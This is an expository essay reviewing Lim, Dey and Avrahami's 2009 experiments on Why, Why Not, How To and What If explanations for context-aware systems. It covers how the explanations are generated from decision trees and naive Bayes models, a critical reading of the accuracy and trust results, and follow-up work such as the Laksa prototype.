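# Lim, Dey and Avrahami's 2009 study of "why" and "why not" explanations for context-aware systems

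## The questions users ask and how a system can answer them

A context-aware system senses its user's situation, such as place or activity, and acts on it without waiting for an instruction. In *Why and why not explanations improve the intelligibility of context-aware intelligent systems*, Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) compared four kinds of automatic explanation in two online experiments with 211 participants. They found that explaining why the system had acted as it did improved both understanding and trust.

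Lim (2012), in *Improving Understanding and Trust with Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications*, later illustrated the problem with a phone application that detects a conversation and suppresses incoming calls. As long as the application works correctly, the phone's owner has no reason to think about it. When it suppresses a call that the owner was waiting for, the owner has very little information to explain why, because they could not see the sensing or the inference.

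### Why sensed input is a problem for users

Older software responds to what people type and click. In *Providing Architectural Support for Building Context-Aware Applications*, Dey contrasted this explicit input with context, the implicit information an application can pick up from its surroundings. The difference matters when something goes wrong, because people can review a command they typed but may not know about a microphone reading their phone acted on.

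In *Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001), Bellotti and Edwards argued that a context-aware system must be able to show its users what it knows, how it knows it and what it is doing about it. They called this capacity intelligibility and illustrated it with a thermostat. If a room is hot and the thermostat shows a reasonable setting, the owner can conclude that the air conditioner is faulty, because she knows roughly how it works and can see the set temperature. If the thermostat, or just the set temperature, were hidden, she could no longer tell a fault from a bad setting.

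Dey and two co-authors had proposed building context-aware applications from reusable components, with sensing and inference kept separate from the application itself. Bellotti and Edwards objected that such an application has no access to the reasoning behind its inputs, so it cannot give users an explanation. They also wanted users to keep control, arguing that no sensor can determine what a person wants. For example, a homeowner who has just come back from a jog may find her usual temperature too warm. The 2009 study, which Dey co-wrote, addresses their concern about explanation and mostly leaves control aside.

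People may not work out a system's rules just by using it. *How it Works*, a 2007 paper by Tullio, Dey and colleagues, reported a six-week field study of screens outside four managers' offices. The screens showed, on a scale from red to green, how open each manager was to interruption, as estimated by software from signals such as keyboard activity and sound. The researchers repeatedly interviewed eight of the managers' staff about how they thought the system worked. Over the weeks, the staff dropped many of their wrong ideas about what the system was sensing, but their broader beliefs about how it reasoned hardly changed, even when those beliefs were wrong and new evidence contradicted them.

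Those screens in one of the two buildings already gave a basic explanation, listing up to three inputs that contributed most to the current estimate. Tullio and colleagues judged that such simple feedback may not be enough. The sample was small, with eight people in one university department, but the study suggests that users do not reliably correct their mental models (their own accounts of how the system works) through use. It does not establish what a better explanation would contain.

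### Five questions

One way to decide what an explanation should contain is to start with what people want to know. In *Organising User Interfaces Around Reflective Accounts* (1996), Dourish, Adler and Smith argued that people improvise at work, based partly on what they believe about the state of their machines. People want to know what a machine is doing, how much it has done, what it will do next and why it did what it did.

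Dourish and colleagues give the example of a photocopier that runs out of paper halfway through making six double-sided copies of a 20-page document. Depending on the copier, it may have finished three complete copies or half of each of the six. The user needs to know which, for instance to decide whether to let a colleague use the machine first, and an interface that shows only routine progress is no help. Dourish and colleagues proposed that each component of a system should supply an account of its own behaviour, causally linked to that behaviour. The account may leave out detail, but what it includes must be accurate.

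Lim and colleagues adapted these ideas into five questions for context-aware systems:

- **What:** What did the system do?
- **Why:** Why did the system do that?
- **Why Not:** Why did the system not do something else?
- **What If:** What would the system do if the situation were different in some stated way?
- **How To:** How can the user get the system to do a particular thing, given the current situation?

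What and Why are worded much like questions on the 1996 list, and What If is similar to "What will it do next?". The 1996 list does not include Why Not.

The five questions also fit the cognitive scientist Donald Norman's earlier distinction between two gaps that separate people from machines. The gulf of evaluation is the gap between what a system has done and what its user can understand of it, while the gulf of execution is the gap between what a user wants and the actions that would achieve it. What, Why and Why Not concern something that has already happened or failed to happen, so they belong to the gulf of evaluation. What If and How To help a user decide what to do next, so they belong to the gulf of execution.

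The experiments tested only four of the questions. A separate What explanation would have told participants nothing new, because the answer to What is the system's output. Every participant saw the inputs and outputs, including those in the None condition, the comparison group that received no explanation.

By 2009, several systems already answered questions of this kind. MYCIN, a 1970s medical expert system that advised on bacterial infections, let physicians ask why it was requesting a piece of information and how it had reached a conclusion, and it answered by displaying the rules it was using. In 2004 Ko and Myers, in *Designing the Whyline*, described a debugging tool for Alice, an environment for building interactive 3D worlds. The tool offered programmers menus of "why did" and "why didn't" questions about what had just happened on screen. This choice was based on earlier observations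 of novice and expert Alice programmers, in which 68% of their questions were "why didn't" questions. In 2006 Myers, Weitzman and colleagues, in *Answering Why and Why Not Questions in User Interfaces*, described Crystal, a framework that let everyday desktop applications answer both kinds of question. They had in mind programs like Microsoft Word, whose automatic features can confuse experts as well as beginners.

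In user testing, the Whyline cut debugging time by an average factor of 7.8 across six matched debugging episodes. In 90 minutes, the five programmers who had it completed an average of 3.2 of six tasks, compared with 2.25 for four programmers in an earlier study without it. Because these comparisons were between having the whole tool and not having it, they cannot separate the contribution of the "why did" answers from that of the "why didn't" answers. Researchers had compared other kinds of explanation in expert systems and recommender systems before 2009, but the work on MYCIN, the Whyline and Crystal did not establish how answers to Why, Why Not, What If and How To questions compare with one another. The designer of a context-aware system with room for only one or two of these would need to know that.

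### Reading explanations off a decision tree

Lim and colleagues generated their explanations from a decision tree, a model that reaches its output through a series of tests on the inputs, each choosing the next branch. In one of their examples the system takes three readings from a person, Body Temperature, Heart Rate and Pace, and outputs either Exercising or Not Exercising. The tree below is a reconstruction that fits the explanations in the paper:

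- If Pace is 3 or less, the output is Exercising when Body Temperature is above 5, and Not Exercising otherwise.
- If Pace is above 3, the output is Exercising when Heart Rate is above 1, and Not Exercising otherwise.

The numbers are points on arbitrary scales, not degrees or beats per minute. For example, a person might have Body Temperature 4, Heart Rate 1 and Pace 2. Pace is not above 3, so the system tests Body Temperature next. That is not above 5, so the system outputs Not Exercising without testing Heart Rate.

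To produce a Why explanation, the program uses the current readings to follow a path from the top of the tree to the output, recording the condition that holds at each test. These conditions form the reasoning trace, and joining them with "and" gives the explanation "Body Temperature≤5 and Pace≤3".

Any reading that satisfies those two conditions will come out as Not Exercising, whatever the Heart Rate. Other readings can produce the same output, but a user could easily take the explanation to mean that only those conditions do, and wrongly conclude that raising Pace above 3 is enough to count as exercise. With Body Temperature 4, Heart Rate 1 and Pace 4, the output is still Not Exercising, because the system then tests Heart Rate and the reading fails that test.

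A Why Not explanation takes more work. When the user asks why the output was not Exercising, the program has to choose between the tree's two paths to Exercising. It compares what actually happened with every path that leads to the output the user asked about, and picks the path with the fewest differences.

In the example, one path to Exercising requires Pace≤3 and Body Temperature>5. The person's readings meet the first condition but not the second, so this path has one difference. The other path requires Pace>3 and Heart Rate>1, and the readings meet neither condition, so it has two. The program therefore chooses the first path and reports the condition that held, followed by the one that did not: "Pace≤3, but not Body Temperature>5".

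Picking the nearest path keeps the answer short and assumes that users want to hear about the smallest change that would have changed the outcome. This seems a sensible default, but a user who was wondering about Heart Rate gets an answer that does not mention it.

For a How To explanation, the user names the output they want and fixes some of the inputs. The program again starts from the paths that end in that output. It discards any path that the fixed values rule out and reports what the remaining paths require of the other inputs. Suppose the user asks for Exercising with Heart Rate fixed at 1 and Pace at 2. The program discards the path through Heart Rate because that path requires a Pace above 3. It then reports that Body Temperature must be above 5, the same condition it reported as missing in the Why Not explanation.

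Sometimes no value of an input will produce the result the user wants. For example, a user might fix Body Temperature at 4 and Heart Rate at 1, then ask what Pace would give Exercising. If Pace is 3 or less, the system tests Body Temperature, and 4 fails. If Pace is above 3, it tests Heart Rate, and 1 fails. No Pace therefore gives Exercising, but if the user raises Heart Rate to 2, any Pace above 3 does.

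The program answers a What If question without a search, by running the tree on values the user enters. For example, Body Temperature 4, Heart Rate 2 and Pace 4 give Exercising, because Pace is above 3 and Heart Rate is above 1. The user sees only the output, not the conditions behind it, so they have to work out any general rule by trying different values, which can be slow. To find that the Body Temperature threshold is 5, they have to try values on both sides of it while keeping Pace at 3 or less. With Pace at 4, changing Body Temperature makes no difference.

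All four methods use the same tree that produces the output. In that respect they meet Dourish and colleagues' requirement for an account, and they answer Bellotti and Edwards's concern about applications being cut off from their own inferences. The explanations are partial, but they always reflect the rule the system is using.

### When Why and Why Not amount to the same thing

For the person with Body Temperature 4, Heart Rate 1 and Pace 2, the Why and Why Not explanations look like answers to different questions. Yet both include the condition Pace≤3, and the other halves match too, since a number is 5 or less exactly when it is not above 5:

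(Pace ≤ 3) and (Body Temperature ≤ 5) ⇔ (Pace ≤ 3) and not (Body Temperature > 5)

The two explanations are logically equivalent and differ only in wording. The Why Not version states one condition as a negative and uses "but" to single it out as the obstacle.

This depends partly on the shape of the tree. Every final test leads to Exercising on one side and Not Exercising on the other, so changing the result of that test always changes the output. Whenever the program picks the path that differs only in the final test, the Why Not explanation is the Why explanation with its last condition reversed.

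It need not always pick that path. With Body Temperature 7, Heart Rate 1 and Pace 4, the output is Not Exercising, because Pace is above 3 and Heart Rate is not above 1. Either a higher Heart Rate or a Pace of 3 or less would have changed the output, because Body Temperature is already above 5. If a difference means a condition that the current readings fail, the two paths to Exercising tie at one difference each. An explanation built on the path with the low Pace would be "Body Temperature>5, but not Pace≤3". This is not equivalent to the Why explanation, because it would still be true if Heart Rate rose to 2, but the output would then be Exercising. Larger trees allow more such cases, since one side of a test may end in an output while the other leads to further tests.

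In the simpler case, the Why and Why Not explanations contain the same logical information about the system. If participants who read one understand the system differently from those who read the other, the cause must be how people process the wording.

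## How the explanations were tested and what the results show

Lim and colleagues started with three hypotheses. They expected Why explanations to give people a better understanding of the system, and more trust in it, than no explanation. They expected Why Not explanations to help too, but less than Why explanations. They expected the same of How To and What If explanations.

### What participants did

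Most participants began by studying 24 examples of the system's behavior. Each example showed three input values and the resulting output, and included an explanation in every condition except None. With the explanations removed, participants then answered 15 fill-in-the-blank questions, each a case with a part missing, and three reasoning questions, in which they explained in their own words why the system had behaved as it did. Finally, they completed a survey that included ratings of trust.

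The explanations were gone during the tests, so the scores reflect what people had retained rather than how well they could read a rule off the screen. This is a fairly demanding standard. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) reviewed evaluations of this kind for the US defence research agency DARPA in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* and found that few looked directly at users' mental models. They thought prediction tasks combined with interviews were a promising way to do so. The 2009 study used a similar method, with written reasons in place of interviews. The reasons are needed because someone can fill in a blank correctly by guessing, or by remembering a similar example, without understanding the rule.

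Lim and colleagues graded the reasons on a scale from guesses and unintelligible answers to partially and fully correct accounts. They also counted the correct and extraneous rules in each answer, where a "rule" is a single condition on an input. In the earlier example, the person has Body Temperature 4, Heart Rate 1 and Pace 2, and a complete reason for the output Not Exercising contains two rules, Pace≤3 and Body Temperature≤5. Any rule about Heart Rate is extraneous, because the system never tested Heart Rate in that case. Without the count of extraneous rules, participants could look knowledgeable just by mentioning every input.

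### From exercise to A, B and C

In Experiment 1, 53 people learned about the exercise recogniser. Participants' existing knowledge of exercise was a problem because they could use it instead of what the examples had taught them.

In the example tree, when Body Temperature and Heart Rate are both above their thresholds, the output is Exercising whatever the Pace, and when both are below, it is Not Exercising. Common sense gives the same answers, so a participant who had learned nothing from the explanations could still get these cases right. Common sense is unreliable when one reading is above its threshold and the other is below. For example, someone with Body Temperature 7, Heart Rate 1 and Pace 4 is hot and moving fast, yet the system's output is Not Exercising. A participant who gets this wrong may have forgotten the rule or may not believe it.

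The same difficulty affects the other two measures. Participants' written reasons might describe how exercise works rather than how the system does, and they might give a low trust rating because the rule seemed silly, even if the explanation conveyed it well. The accuracy, reasons and trust recorded in Experiment 1 are therefore weak evidence about the explanations.

For Experiment 2, Lim and colleagues relabelled the inputs A, B and C so that participants could rely only on what they had seen. This control made the experiment less realistic, because the owner of a phone that suppresses calls already has ideas about what a conversation sounds like, and the phone's explanations may fit or conflict with them. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* later reported four experiments with a similar design, in which people studied explained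 decisions and then predicted new ones unaided. These experiments used both familiar and unfamiliar domains to compare the two, instead of removing familiarity altogether.

### Accuracy and time in Experiment 2

Experiment 2 had 158 participants in five conditions, or about 32 in each. The total is large for the field, since most of the studies Mueller and colleagues reviewed had fewer than 100 participants in total. The main results for three of the conditions are below.

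| Condition | Blanks filled correctly | Out of 15 questions | Mean trust rating | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 80.0% | about 12 | 3.26 | 26.3 |
| Why Not | 74.2% | about 11 | 3.0 | 22.0 |
| None | 61.7% | about 9 | 2.46 | 17.0 |

On average, participants given Why explanations got nearly three more answers right than those given no explanation, and participants given Why Not explanations got nearly two more. When the question asked for the missing output, guessing would be right half the time, so the None group had probably not learned very much from its 24 examples. Tullio and colleagues similarly found in their field study that weeks of exposure did little to correct people's beliefs about how the system reasoned.

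The groups that scored higher were also slower. Why participants took over 50% longer per answer than None participants. They had no explanation in front of them to read, so they presumably spent the extra time recalling and applying the rules, whereas someone without a rule could only guess and move on. The order reverses for correct answers per minute, with about 2.2 for None, 2.0 for Why Not and 1.8 for Why.

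I would not take this as an argument for leaving explanations out.

The explanations in this study improved people's accuracy, but people took longer. Mueller and colleagues point out that a measure of performance has to balance time against the consequences of mistakes, and a quick wrong guess about what a system will do is not very useful.

### Did the negative wording cause the difference?

Why explanations worked better than Why Not explanations, even though the two often carry the same logical information. Lim and colleagues suggested that the negative wording of Why Not explanations stopped people from joining the two rules into a single condition. Participants' written reasons were consistent with this. Why participants gave more complete reasons, while Why Not participants were more likely to learn a correct rule without combining it with the other.

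The accuracy scores are at least compatible with it. Suppose a participant learned from the example tree only that a Body Temperature above 5 means Exercising. That rule gives the right output for six of the eight possible combinations of results on the tree's three tests. The participant would therefore score about 75% if the questions were spread evenly over the combinations and always required the participant to supply the output. The Why Not average of 74.2% is close to this, though it could equally come from a mixture of people who understood everything and people who guessed.

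*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018), which covers how people interpret rule-based models, independently supports the idea that negatives are hard. It discourages the use of "not" because it takes more mental effort to process and people may later forget that a piece of information was negated. Forgetting would be especially damaging in the 2009 tests, since participants had to work from memory. Someone who read "Pace≤3, but not Body Temperature>5" and forgot the "not" would remember the exact conditions for the opposite output.

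People can also misread "and". *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) describes an experiment in which one group of crowd workers answered extra test questions, intended to ensure that they understood "and" in its strict logical sense. Misreading "and" is unlikely to explain the 2009 result, however, because the explanations that used the word worked better.

Still, the negative-wording account is an interpretation made after the fact, because no condition varied the wording alone. The "but" might matter as much as the negative. Comparing the original with a version that keeps the "but" and drops the negative, such as "Pace≤3, but Body Temperature≤5", would show whether the "but" or the negative causes the harm.

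Another possibility, unrelated to wording, is that some Why Not participants may have had less information than the Why group. When two paths tie and the program chooses the one with a different Pace, the Why Not explanation omits a reading that decided the output. In the example tree, such ties arise in four of the eight combinations, whenever Body Temperature and Heart Rate point in opposite directions. How much this matters depends on how the program broke ties and which examples participants saw.

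The experiment also left little room for the usual advantage of Why Not explanations, which is that they can be shorter. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, gives the example of a software agent that acts on beliefs, desires and intentions to fetch coffee. The full answer to why the agent got out its own staff card has six parts, but the answer to why it did so instead of borrowing a colleague's card has only two, because the question rules out the rest. Winikoff tested such answers on people and found some evidence that they preferred the shorter, contrastive ones. In a tree with two outputs and two conditions per path, nothing can be cut, so a Why Not explanation is as long as a Why explanation and also contains a negative.

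### How To and What If

How To explanations improved accuracy slightly over the None condition, and What If explanations did not improve it. These results give little support to the third hypothesis, but the study's design makes it hard to tell how much of the weak results is due to the explanations themselves.

Participants in these two conditions saw 12 complete examples instead of 24. They chose the other 12 themselves by entering values and seeing how the system responded. The What If group saw only the output for the inputs they entered, which is the same information the None group got from each example. In effect, both groups saw 24 sets of inputs with their outputs and differed only in who picked half of them, so it is not surprising that they scored about the same. The result suggests that people do not learn more from examples they choose than from ones they are given, at least when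 they choose only 12, but it does not show that What If explanations are useless.

A How To explanation reveals part of a rule, but participants had only 12 chances to see one, and what they learned depended on asking useful questions. The Why group read 24 explanations. If those were spread evenly over a tree with four paths, each complete rule appeared six times.

The tests also suited Why and Why Not explanations better than How To and What If, because participants had to work out or explain the system's outputs. How To and What If explanations are meant to help users decide what to do next. A fairer test of these two would give participants a goal, such as changing the output without changing a particular input, and measure whether they reached it and how many attempts they needed. The 2009 study doesn't rule out that How To explanations would do best on such a task.

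### How strong is the evidence on trust?

Mean trust was highest with Why explanations (3.26), followed by Why Not (3.0) and None (2.46). For the contrast between Why and None, Lim, Dey and Avrahami report F[1,153]=8.26 and p<.001, but an F of 8.26 with those degrees of freedom corresponds to a p value of about .005. The difference is statistically significant either way, so the error affects only how strong the evidence looks.

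Why Not did not differ significantly from None on trust. Lim and colleagues do not report a direct comparison of Why and Why Not for trust, which would be needed to conclude that only Why explanations build trust.

The published figures allow a rough estimate. If the five groups were of about equal size, a difference of 0.80 between Why and None with an F of 8.26 implies a standard error of about 0.28 for the difference between any two group means. The approximate 95% intervals are then:

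- **Why minus None:** 0.80, with an interval from 0.25 to 1.35.
- **Why Not minus None:** 0.54, with an interval from −0.01 to 1.09.
- **Why minus Why Not:** 0.26, with an interval from −0.29 to 0.81.

The difference in trust between Why Not and None falls just short of significance, and the difference between Why and Why Not is smaller than its standard error. The data are therefore compatible with Why Not explanations building as much trust as Why explanations, or building no trust.

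The statistician Andrew Gelman (2019), in *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052*, gives an example that fits this case well. Two identical experiments could easily produce p values of .005 and .2, and most researchers would call the first strong evidence and the second no evidence. Yet the two results differ by only 1.1 standard errors.

The data therefore do not show that both kinds of explanation improve trust. The paper's abstract attributes stronger feelings of trust only to Why explanations, and describes Why Not explanations as giving "lower understanding yet adequate performance".

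Because the inputs were called A, B and C, participants had no stake in the output and no outside knowledge to check it against. For them, "trust" may have meant little more than a feeling that the system was predictable. A single average for trust cannot separate that feeling from other aspects of trust, but a questionnaire with subscales can. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), a study of explanations for an optimisation task, used one with six subscales. Explanations raised overall trust and scores for reliability and competence, but did not improve scores for understanding and predictability as consistently.

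Some of the increase might also come from receiving any explanation, even a poor one. Testing this would require a comparison group that received deliberately poor explanations, and neither the 2009 study nor any other in Mueller and colleagues' review included one. However, Winikoff found no clear benefit from explanations over none, and in some situations a full explanation did worse than no explanation.

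The most serious limit is that the system in the experiments never made a mistake that participants could recognise. It always followed its tree, and in Experiment 2 the labels were too abstract for any output to look wrong. Higher trust is useful only if the system deserves it, and these ratings cannot distinguish users with good grounds for trust from those who merely feel reassured. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) raised a general concern about evaluations that rely on such ratings or on stand-in tasks, such as predicting a system's output. Testing whether Why explanations lead to well-placed trust would require a system that is sometimes wrong, explanations that reveal the faulty rule, and participants who must decide whether to follow the system.

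## Choosing explanations for working applications

In both experiments, participants got the explanation assigned to their condition, whether or not they wanted it, and every explanation came from a small decision tree. A real application may use a different kind of model, and its output will sometimes be wrong. Lim and Dey spent the next few years studying these complications, starting with what people want to know.

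### What people ask and what they say they want

In *Assessing Demand for Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications*, also from 2009, Lim and Dey showed 250 people scenarios of such applications in use and recorded their questions. People asked "why" (19.0%) more often than "how" (13.4%) or "why not" (8.2%), and almost never asked "what if" (0.5%).

Participants requested Why Not explanations more often when the application in the scenario behaved inappropriately. This makes sense, because someone who asks why a phone didn't ring must have expected it to ring. It also fits the large share of "why didn't" questions among Ko and Myers's programmers, since people usually debug when something has gone wrong. The overall figure of 8.2% therefore understates how useful Why Not explanations are when users most need help.

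An application usually cannot detect that a user expected a different output, or determine which one. This makes it hard to offer a Why Not explanation unprompted at the right time. It is easier to let users request the explanation and specify the output they expected.

In a second experiment, with 610 people, Lim and Dey asked directly which kinds of information people would want. Stated demand for What If was far higher than in the first experiment, which had counted only the questions people thought of unprompted. The second counted offers of information that people could accept without giving anything up. Neither experiment measured how often people would use a What If feature, but together they suggest that few users will look for one unless the application makes it visible.

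The second experiment also found that Why explanations did not raise satisfaction, although they had raised trust in the experiment with inputs A, B and C. These results are compatible, because participants in the earlier experiment had to learn a rule and pass a test, and the explanations helped them do it. Someone reading a scenario has no such task. An explanation can also improve people's understanding of an application but disappoint them by revealing how crude its rule is, which could not happen with abstract labels.

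### Explaining a model that has no path

The methods for decision trees follow a path through the model, but many models have no such path. In *Toolkit to Support Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications* (2010), Lim and Dey presented software that generates explanations from four types of model: rules, decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and hidden Markov models (which infer a sequence of hidden states from a sequence of readings). The toolkit answers the five questions from the 2009 paper and adds three more explanation types. Inputs lists the readings the system used, Outputs lists the values it could have given, and Certainty gives the system's confidence.

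Naive Bayes has no path to report as a short list of conditions, because every input contributes to the result. The classifier starts with each output's prior probability, which is how common that output is, and combines it with how likely each reading would be under that output.

The toolkit instead reports weights of evidence. To compare two outputs, it divides the probability of a reading under one output by its probability under the other and takes the logarithm. A positive weight favours the first output and a negative weight favours the second. Suppose a phone has to decide whether it is hearing Talking or Music, which are equally common, and it has one reading for silence and one for pitch:

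| | Under Talking | Under Music | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Silence reading | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 1.39 |
| Pitch reading | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Combined | | | 2 | 0.69 |

The ratios multiply, so their logarithms add: ln 4 + ln 0.5 = ln 2, or about 0.69. The total is positive, so the output is Talking. A combined ratio of 2 means Talking is twice as probable as Music, which gives a certainty of about 67%.

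Because the weights add, an interface can draw them as bars on either side of a line. The Why explanation shows that the silence reading favours Talking more strongly than the pitch reading favours Music. With only two outputs, the same bars answer "Why not Music?", just as the Why and Why Not explanations from a two-output tree are often the same. If Ambient Noise is a third possible output, these bars don't cover it, and the program has to calculate new weights for that comparison.

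This kind of explanation takes more effort to read than a reasoning trace, which leaves out inputs that the tree never tested. A full set of weights has a bar for every input, and the user has to judge by eye which side outweighs the other.

The bars can also mislead users while describing the model accurately, because naive Bayes treats the inputs as independent of one another once the output is known. Suppose the phone had a second measure of silence that always matched the first. The total would rise to 1.39 + 1.39 − 0.69, or about 2.08, making Talking eight times as probable as Music and raising the certainty to 89%. The second measure would add no information, but the user would see two bars that looked like separate evidence.

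### Finding faults in a real application

Lim and Dey built the toolkit into Laksa, a prototype that tells a user's contacts whether she is available (*Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application*, 2011). Laksa applies rules to her location, motion, sound, ringer setting and calendar, and to who is asking. It classifies motion with a decision tree and sound with naive Bayes. If her status is wrong, the cause could be a rule she has forgotten or a wrong reading that the rules used.

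Lim and Dey recruited 13 people and analysed data from 12, because one stopped after the training scenario. Each participant moved around a university campus, acting out three to six of seven scenarios and thinking aloud while using Laksa. The researchers ran the interface on a tablet and used recorded sensor data so they could control what went wrong.

In one scenario, the participant was squatting to get a book from a low library shelf when her phone rang loudly with a call from a coworker. She had to find out why Laksa had not shown her as unavailable. The cause was that Laksa had wrongly identified her location as an office near the library.

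Participants used explanations most when Laksa seemed to have made a mistake, and several asked Why first, almost by instinct. Those who had expected a particular status could ask Why Not, but many took the longer route of asking How To and comparing the answer with the current inputs themselves. In the library scenario, one participant asked when she would be Semi-Available and got three conditions to check, whereas a Why Not explanation would have identified the one that mattered. She then saw the library listed as a required place and thought this meant Laksa had detected that she was there.

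Here Why Not explanations were shorter, an advantage they could not have had in the earlier experiments, but their wording may still have put people off. One participant complained about the "excessive use of negatives". This is only one complaint, but it fits the reason Lim, Dey and Avrahami gave for Why Not explanations doing worse than Why explanations. Another participant, after trying both types several times, realised that Why Not explanations gave similar information about motion with less effort.

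A designer could keep the answer short but phrase it without a negative. "Semi-Available needs Place to be Library, but Place is Office" gives both the required and current values of Place, which would have prevented the misreading in the library scenario.

Laksa offered What If explanations only for availability, because users cannot meaningfully change something like the entropy of a sound. In the library scenario, one participant set Place to Library and Ringer to Silent and saw Semi-Available, the status she should have had. This suggested that the rule worked and that a reading was wrong. Other participants made mistakes. One changed three inputs without noticing that her schedule was still set to Work, and the result confused her. What If explanations can help people find faults, a use the 2009 tests did not measure, but only if users set up the situation correctly.

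The amount of detail also caused trouble. Explanations of availability could contain up to nine reasons, but most participants paid attention to only one to three features of motion and sound. One participant suggested showing no more than three or four reasons. Another grew tired of asking and felt she was learning less about her friend as she went on.

Some participants focused on a single factor. One decided that a friend at the office must be unavailable, although the rule also required the friend to be talking, and he kept looking for clues to support this. The Why Not group in the earlier experiment had a similar problem, but in Laksa it also arose with Why explanations, so negative wording is unlikely to be the only cause.

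Lim and Dey recommended offering only one to three types of question at a time, in this order:

1. Show the output and its certainty.
2. Let the user ask Why, look at the inputs or see how probable the other outputs were.
3. Then offer Why Not, or How To alongside the inputs.

Users could get a What If explanation by changing the inputs they were viewing. This order starts with the simplest information and introduces Why Not once the user has an alternative in mind, which matches the explanations people wanted in the scenarios. Lim and Dey had not yet tested this order, and they cautioned that the explanations people find easiest to use may not be the best for understanding.

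### When an explanation exposes a weakness

The library scenario also showed that the same explanation can lead people to opposite judgements. At first, four participants were annoyed with Laksa, while two blamed themselves for not silencing the phone. Two of the four then decided that the coworker should have seen where they were and not called. When participants saw that the displayed status was wrong, they all blamed Laksa.

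The explanations showed that the location sensing was poor. Three participants forgave Laksa because they could see that two neighbouring places were hard to tell apart and understood that they would need to change a setting. Two judged it more harshly because they wrongly expected indoor sensing to be as precise as GPS is outdoors.

Five people are too few to estimate how common each reaction is, but an average trust rating would have hidden how differently they reacted. The two harsher judgements rested on a false belief that the explanation did not correct. A sentence about why location is hard to sense indoors might have helped those two people more than further detail about the inference.

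Participants had to decide for themselves how high a certainty score should be before they trusted it. One thought anything above 50% was "good enough". Another accepted that a friend was listening to music because Laksa was 93% certain, and was confused to learn that the friend was in a meeting. Laksa's sound classifier was naive Bayes, which can be overconfident when its inputs overlap, as the example with two silence measures shows. Before displaying such a percentage, a designer should check that the system is right about 93% of the time when it reports 93%.

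Later in 2011, Lim and Dey published a large controlled study of explanations that reveal how certain a system is, using one application that sensed location and another that sensed sound. Explanations improved people's impressions of applications with high certainty, but did harm when an application behaved appropriately with low certainty. In *Show or Suppress?* (2021), Wang, Zhang and Lim summarise the result as showing that displaying high uncertainty lowers trust even when the system behaves correctly.

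For example, someone may be satisfied when her phone goes quiet during a meeting, but then see this as luck if she learns that the phone had calculated only a 55% chance that she was in one.

Whether the loss of trust is bad depends on whether the 55% is accurate. If it is, the phone will be wrong in about 45 of every 100 such cases, and she has good reason to rely on it less. The aim should be appropriate reliance, which means following a system when it is right and not when it is wrong, and a lower trust rating can be a step towards that.

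Hiding the application's certainty would protect its reputation but leave the user worse informed. When certainty is low, it would often be better to change what the application does, for example by making the phone vibrate instead of silencing it. But if the percentage is too low because the model is badly calibrated, showing it will put people off a system that deserves more trust.

### How often people want an explanation

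Many everyday systems make mistakes that have only minor consequences for their users. In *Are Explanations Always Important?*, Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012) studied such systems already in use. They interviewed 21 people and found that users could sometimes understand a system without an explanation, and that viewing one usually seemed to take more effort than the expected benefit justified. They then ran a two-week diary study with 14 people, who wanted an explanation in only 7% of their entries.

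At that rate, an application that explained itself every time would give people unwanted explanations in about 13 cases out of 14. This is a strong argument against automatic explanations in low-stakes systems, but a weaker one against making explanations available. The 7% may include the cases where something had gone wrong, and people may want explanations more often from a system that can make them miss an important call. The figure also does not contradict the 19.0% who asked why in Lim and Dey's scenarios, because a scenario draws people's attention to an incident and invites questions about it.

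Lim concluded in his 2012 thesis that people are willing to use well-designed explanation features, and that these can improve understanding and trust. This is compatible with the diary study's findings if people are willing mainly when they have a reason to ask. When Laksa's participants checked on a friend, most looked only at the friend's current place, motion and sound, but those who suspected a mistake investigated further.

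## How later research used and challenged the findings

In *PervasiveCrystal* (2010), Vermeulen, Vanderhulst and colleagues cited the 2009 experiments as a reason to let people question a room full of sensors and screens. In their example, a museum visitor named Bob waves at a display to start a film and is puzzled when the lights go out. One rule plays the film when a camera detects motion, and another turns off the lights whenever a film is playing. Bob picks "Why did the lights go out?" from a menu, and the system shows how the two rules led from the motion to the lights going out. Later he waves again and nothing happens. He asks a Why Not question, the system answers that it sensed no motion, and he notices that the camera is unplugged.

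Each answer also has buttons for reversing what the system did or making it do something it hadn't done. This gives users some of the control that Bellotti and Edwards wanted, which the 2009 study did not cover. In a pilot, all five participants found the causes of the events they had to explain, and three used the controls without help. The main problem was that the menu filled with questions when many events happened in a short time.

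Why Not questions were harder to answer in Vermeulen and colleagues' software than they are with a small decision tree. An event might not have happened because its trigger never occurred or because some condition was false, and the program listed every possible cause. The researchers noted that the number of possibilities grows exponentially as the environment becomes more complex. Their software also worked only with rules developers had written, not with learned models such as decision trees.

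Their summary of the 2009 study claims more than its data support. They wrote that Why and Why Not questions were the most effective, and that supporting them would lead to better understanding and stronger feelings of trust. But the effect of Why Not explanations on trust was not statistically significant, and the participants read explanations without asking any questions. Lim himself later used similar shorthand when he, Yang and colleagues wrote in *Why these Explanations?* (2019) that Why and Why Not had been "most effective in promoting system understanding and trust".

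### From a ranking to a set of questions

By 2019 Lim was less interested in which explanation was best overall. He and Dey had found that people used different explanations to reach the same goal. For example, to learn how a phone application would behave in a new situation, some people used What If, while others acted out the situation and then read the Why explanation.

The 2019 paper therefore matches explanations to users' goals, using a framework that Wang, Yang, Abdul and Lim published the same year to connect human reasoning with explanation techniques. It recommends Inputs, Why and Why Not for finding the cause of an output. It recommends Certainty and a new type called When, which shows example cases that lead to a given output, for forming a general picture of the system. How To and What If are for predicting and controlling what the system does next.

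This scheme comes from theories of reasoning, and Lim and colleagues did not test it in that paper. The 2009 results fit it only partly. Many of the questions in those experiments asked participants to predict an output, a task the scheme assigns to How To and What If explanations, yet Why explanations produced the highest scores. But the How To and What If groups had a poorer set of examples to learn from, so the results don't refute the scheme.

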